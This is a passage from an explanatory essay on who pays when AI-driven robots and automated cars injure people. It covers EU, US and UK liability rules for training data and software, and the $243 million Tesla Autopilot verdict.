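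However, the recitals exclude information, the content of digital files such as e-books, and bare source code from the definition of a product. They make an exception for digital manufacturing files, such as the design for a 3D-printed part, because these directly control a machine that makes something. A training dataset is more like a textbook than a design file, because the network learns from it. The robot ships with the network's weights but not the training images, so it is hard to describe the dataset as integrated into the robot.

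The second reading seems stronger for a dataset that a supplier delivers once, before training. A live feed of labelled maps, which updates the robot's information on roadworks every morning, looks much more like traffic data. No court has yet decided either case under the new rules.

The woman in the wheelchair would rarely be worse off if the dataset is only information, because the trained network is software and the robot's manufacturer is liable for it anyway. The distinction matters mainly if the manufacturer is bankrupt. Even then, a data supplier that counted as a component maker would have a good defence. Article 11 exempts a component maker if the product's defect results from its design or from the manufacturer's instructions, and the annotation company marked people on foot because the manufacturer told it to.

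The supplier would lose that defence if its staff hadn't followed the guide, for example if they had clicked through the pictures without looking. If the dataset isn't a component, the manufacturer can still sue the supplier for breach of contract. The victim might also have a negligence claim, but she would have to show that the supplier owed a duty of care to strangers. An employed annotator isn't a manufacturer, whether or not the dataset is a component.

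The directive doesn't apply to open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a robot and sells the robot is liable for the software's defects. A manufacturer that builds on a university's free open-source detector therefore can't pass a claim on to the university under the directive.

### Safety rules that can help a victim

If a product breaches safety law, a court may presume that it is defective, so rules about training data can affect liability as well as regulatory compliance. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A developer would struggle to show that a pavement dataset with almost no wheelchairs is sufficiently representative.

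The duty doesn't apply to every robot. The AI Act largely leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval rules. It could cover a delivery robot as machinery, but only if the robot's AI is a safety component that an outside body must assess. Under the version passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2028 at the latest. A victim therefore has to establish which version of the act applied when the manufacturer sold the robot.

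The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer could argue that a network with fixed weights no longer evolves. Machinery designed to work with some autonomy must also be able to record data on its safety decisions, and those data must be available for a year. Breaching this kind of logging duty can support a presumption of a defect.

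The Commission had also planned to make negligence claims easier. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's breach of duty had led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claim against the delivery company for choosing a dangerous route still depends on each country's law.

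### A correct label and a $243 million verdict

One well-known American verdict involved an automated car that had detected the victims before the crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. He had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, overriding the system's 45 mph limit for that road. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, killing Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Angulo.

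According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), a Tesla detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked SUV, but gave no warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes. Tesla argued that it had designed the emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a stationary one. The two sides also disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched the braking off.

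Florida law has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use. The second requires the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe. Under either test, the defect must more likely than not have been a substantial cause of the injury, though it needn't be the only cause.

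The victims' lawyers focused on where Tesla let drivers use Autopilot and how it monitored them. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to limited-access highways, but the car allowed it on the road where McGee crashed. Tesla judged drivers' attention by the force of their hands on the steering wheel. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. Each one locked him out of Autopilot, but he had often regained access by parking briefly and setting off again. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly limit his use.

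Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the victims, made an argument about training examples. She wrote that Tesla labelled only barriers on or near highways for its vision software, so letting drivers use Autopilot elsewhere left the software effectively blind to other obstacles. The judge allowed the jury to hear this, which doesn't mean she found it correct. The argument fits poorly with the evidence that the car had detected the SUV and a pedestrian. It is still a useful model for other cases because it connects a gap in the data with a decision about operating limits, and the manufacturer knows about both.

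*Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that the judge dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation before the trial. A manufacturing defect is normally a departure from the intended design, such as a badly fitted brake. Most misclassifications don't fit this definition, because every car with the same model weights would make the same mistake from the same sensor readings. A victim will therefore usually have to challenge the design or the warnings.

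In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, Tesla's exaggerated claims about Autopilot were emphasized at the trial, and there were suggestions that the company had deleted crash data. McGee had settled with the victims separately.

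The split would have had different effects for other victims or in other places:

| Situation | What the manufacturer would owe on the same findings |
|---|---|
| Bystanders in Florida, as in this case | 33% of the losses, plus punitive damages |
| McGee himself, if he had been injured and sued | Nothing in most US states, because he was mostly at fault |
| Bystanders under the EU directive | All of the losses, with a possible claim against McGee for his share; the directive provides only for compensation |

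The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and on 9 November it was still asking the appeals court to set the verdict aside and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. If the court won't overturn the verdict, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*), or about $128 million.

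### Bills in the US Congress

Claims like this one rest on state law, and Congress is considering how much of that law to leave in place for automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to have a safety case and would stop states from banning vehicles that have one. A House panel advanced the bill by 12 to 11 in February, after Debbie Dingell, one of the bill's two sponsors, withdrew her support (Smart Cities Dive (2026)). By June it was still in committee, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). A separate bill with similar rules for driverless lorries had passed another committee by 62 to 2.

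According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, complying with the SELF DRIVE Act would not remove liability under common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims. If that provision becomes law, a victim could still argue that a car with a proper safety case was defective. The manufacturer could use the safety case as evidence of care, and the victim could search it for risks the manufacturer had accepted.

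The *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Congress in August, would abolish common-law liability for failing to build or equip a vehicle beyond what federal safety standards require. No federal standard limits how often a car may mistake a person for something else, so courts would have to decide whether the bill bars claims by victims of such mistakes or doesn't apply where there is no standard to exceed.

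### The United Kingdom

Britain separates compensation from fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect or explain the software, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027, sets out who answers for the driving. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as dangerous driving while the system is in charge, but must respond to any request to take over. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator oversees the vehicle.

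The act also makes it a crime for these companies to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information relevant to safety, with heavier penalties if someone then dies or is seriously injured. This could apply to a company that reported that 97% of labels were correct but left out the 40% figure for people with mobility aids. Such a case would be easier to prove than one about the accident, because the prosecutor would need the two figures rather than a theory of how the network works.

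These rules cover vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. Someone injured by an unauthorised pavement robot has to rely on ordinary negligence or on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the EU's old directive and leaves it uncertain whether software counts as a product. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and a final report should follow late that year. The government will then have to decide whether to legislate.

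### The case for making the manufacturer pay

The argument for strict liability starts with the fact that the manufacturer knows more than the injured person. The manufacturer chose the class list, has the test results and can change the software, while the injured person may not know that there was a threshold. The manufacturer can also spread the cost of injuries across its customers. If a fleet of 50 robots makes 30 deliveries each a day and injures ten people a year, at €20,000 each, compensating all ten would add about 37 cents to each delivery. Without compensation, each injured person would bear the €20,000 alone.

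Strict liability also gives the manufacturer a reason to set its robots' classification thresholds well, because it must pay when a robot fails to recognize a person and hits them, even if no court finds that an engineer was careless. Strict liability can avoid much of the dispute about responsibility gaps too, since injured people receive compensation whether or not anyone had the control over the robot's classification that philosophers require for responsibility.

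But the incentive is lopsided, because injuries lead to claims and needless stops mostly don't. A manufacturer that fears lawsuits may therefore build a robot that often stops needlessly and gets in people's way. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which several business groups filed in support of Tesla, warns that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane would make cars brake for things that aren't there.

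The brief's larger claim is that the verdict will deter companies from offering safety features at all. It argues that no car in 2019 could have prevented McGee's crash, and that the jury punished Tesla for not adding three more features to an already innovative car. This argument is more convincing about emergency braking than about restricting Autopilot to suitable roads. Cummings told the court that General Motors already restricted its system in this way, and Tesla's expert admitted that Tesla could have done the same. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have an interest in the answer, and neither bases its claim on measured effects.

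Making manufacturers pay for every injury could deter them from introducing self-driving cars, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose that over some distance human drivers injure ten pedestrians, six of them through negligence, and that self-driving cars would injure seven. Each injury costs €1 million. If drivers are liable only when they are negligent, their insurers pay €6 million. If manufacturers were liable for every injury, they would pay €7 million, so self-driving cars would cost more to insure even though they injure three fewer people.

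This happens only if the robot's injury rate is between 60% and 100% of the human rate. Waymo calculates that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers around pedestrians, which puts their rate at about 8% of the human one. At that rate, the manufacturer would pay far less than human drivers would. The problem also largely disappears where the keeper of an ordinary car must pay regardless of fault, as in Germany. The example also overstates what manufacturers owe, because even strict liability requires a defect. The objection is therefore strongest for systems that are only slightly safer than people, and for punitive damages, which can be several times the harm and are hard to predict.

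Small companies have more reason to worry about cost, since one serious injury could ruin them. Jones Day reports that insurers are already factoring the new EU rules into premiums and tightening their conditions. The directive gives small software firms some protection by letting the robot's manufacturer agree not to reclaim compensation from them, though the victim can still sue either company.

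Another objection is that a victim can be paid without learning what went wrong. If the manufacturer offers the performer a fair sum in the first week, she has little financial reason to go to court, and she and later performers may never learn why the robot passed so close. Uber's settlement with Herzberg's family had this drawback, and the public learned about the changing labels and the suppressed braking from the NTSB's investigation. The Tesla case went to trial, and the court records show what the car had detected.

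The EU's disclosure rules help only people who sue, and member countries have to publish only final judgments from their higher courts. Making compensation depend on a full explanation would be worse, because injured people would wait years for their money. Legislators can keep compensation quick and separately require the manufacturer to report what the robot detected, which label it used, and what the manufacturer has changed since.
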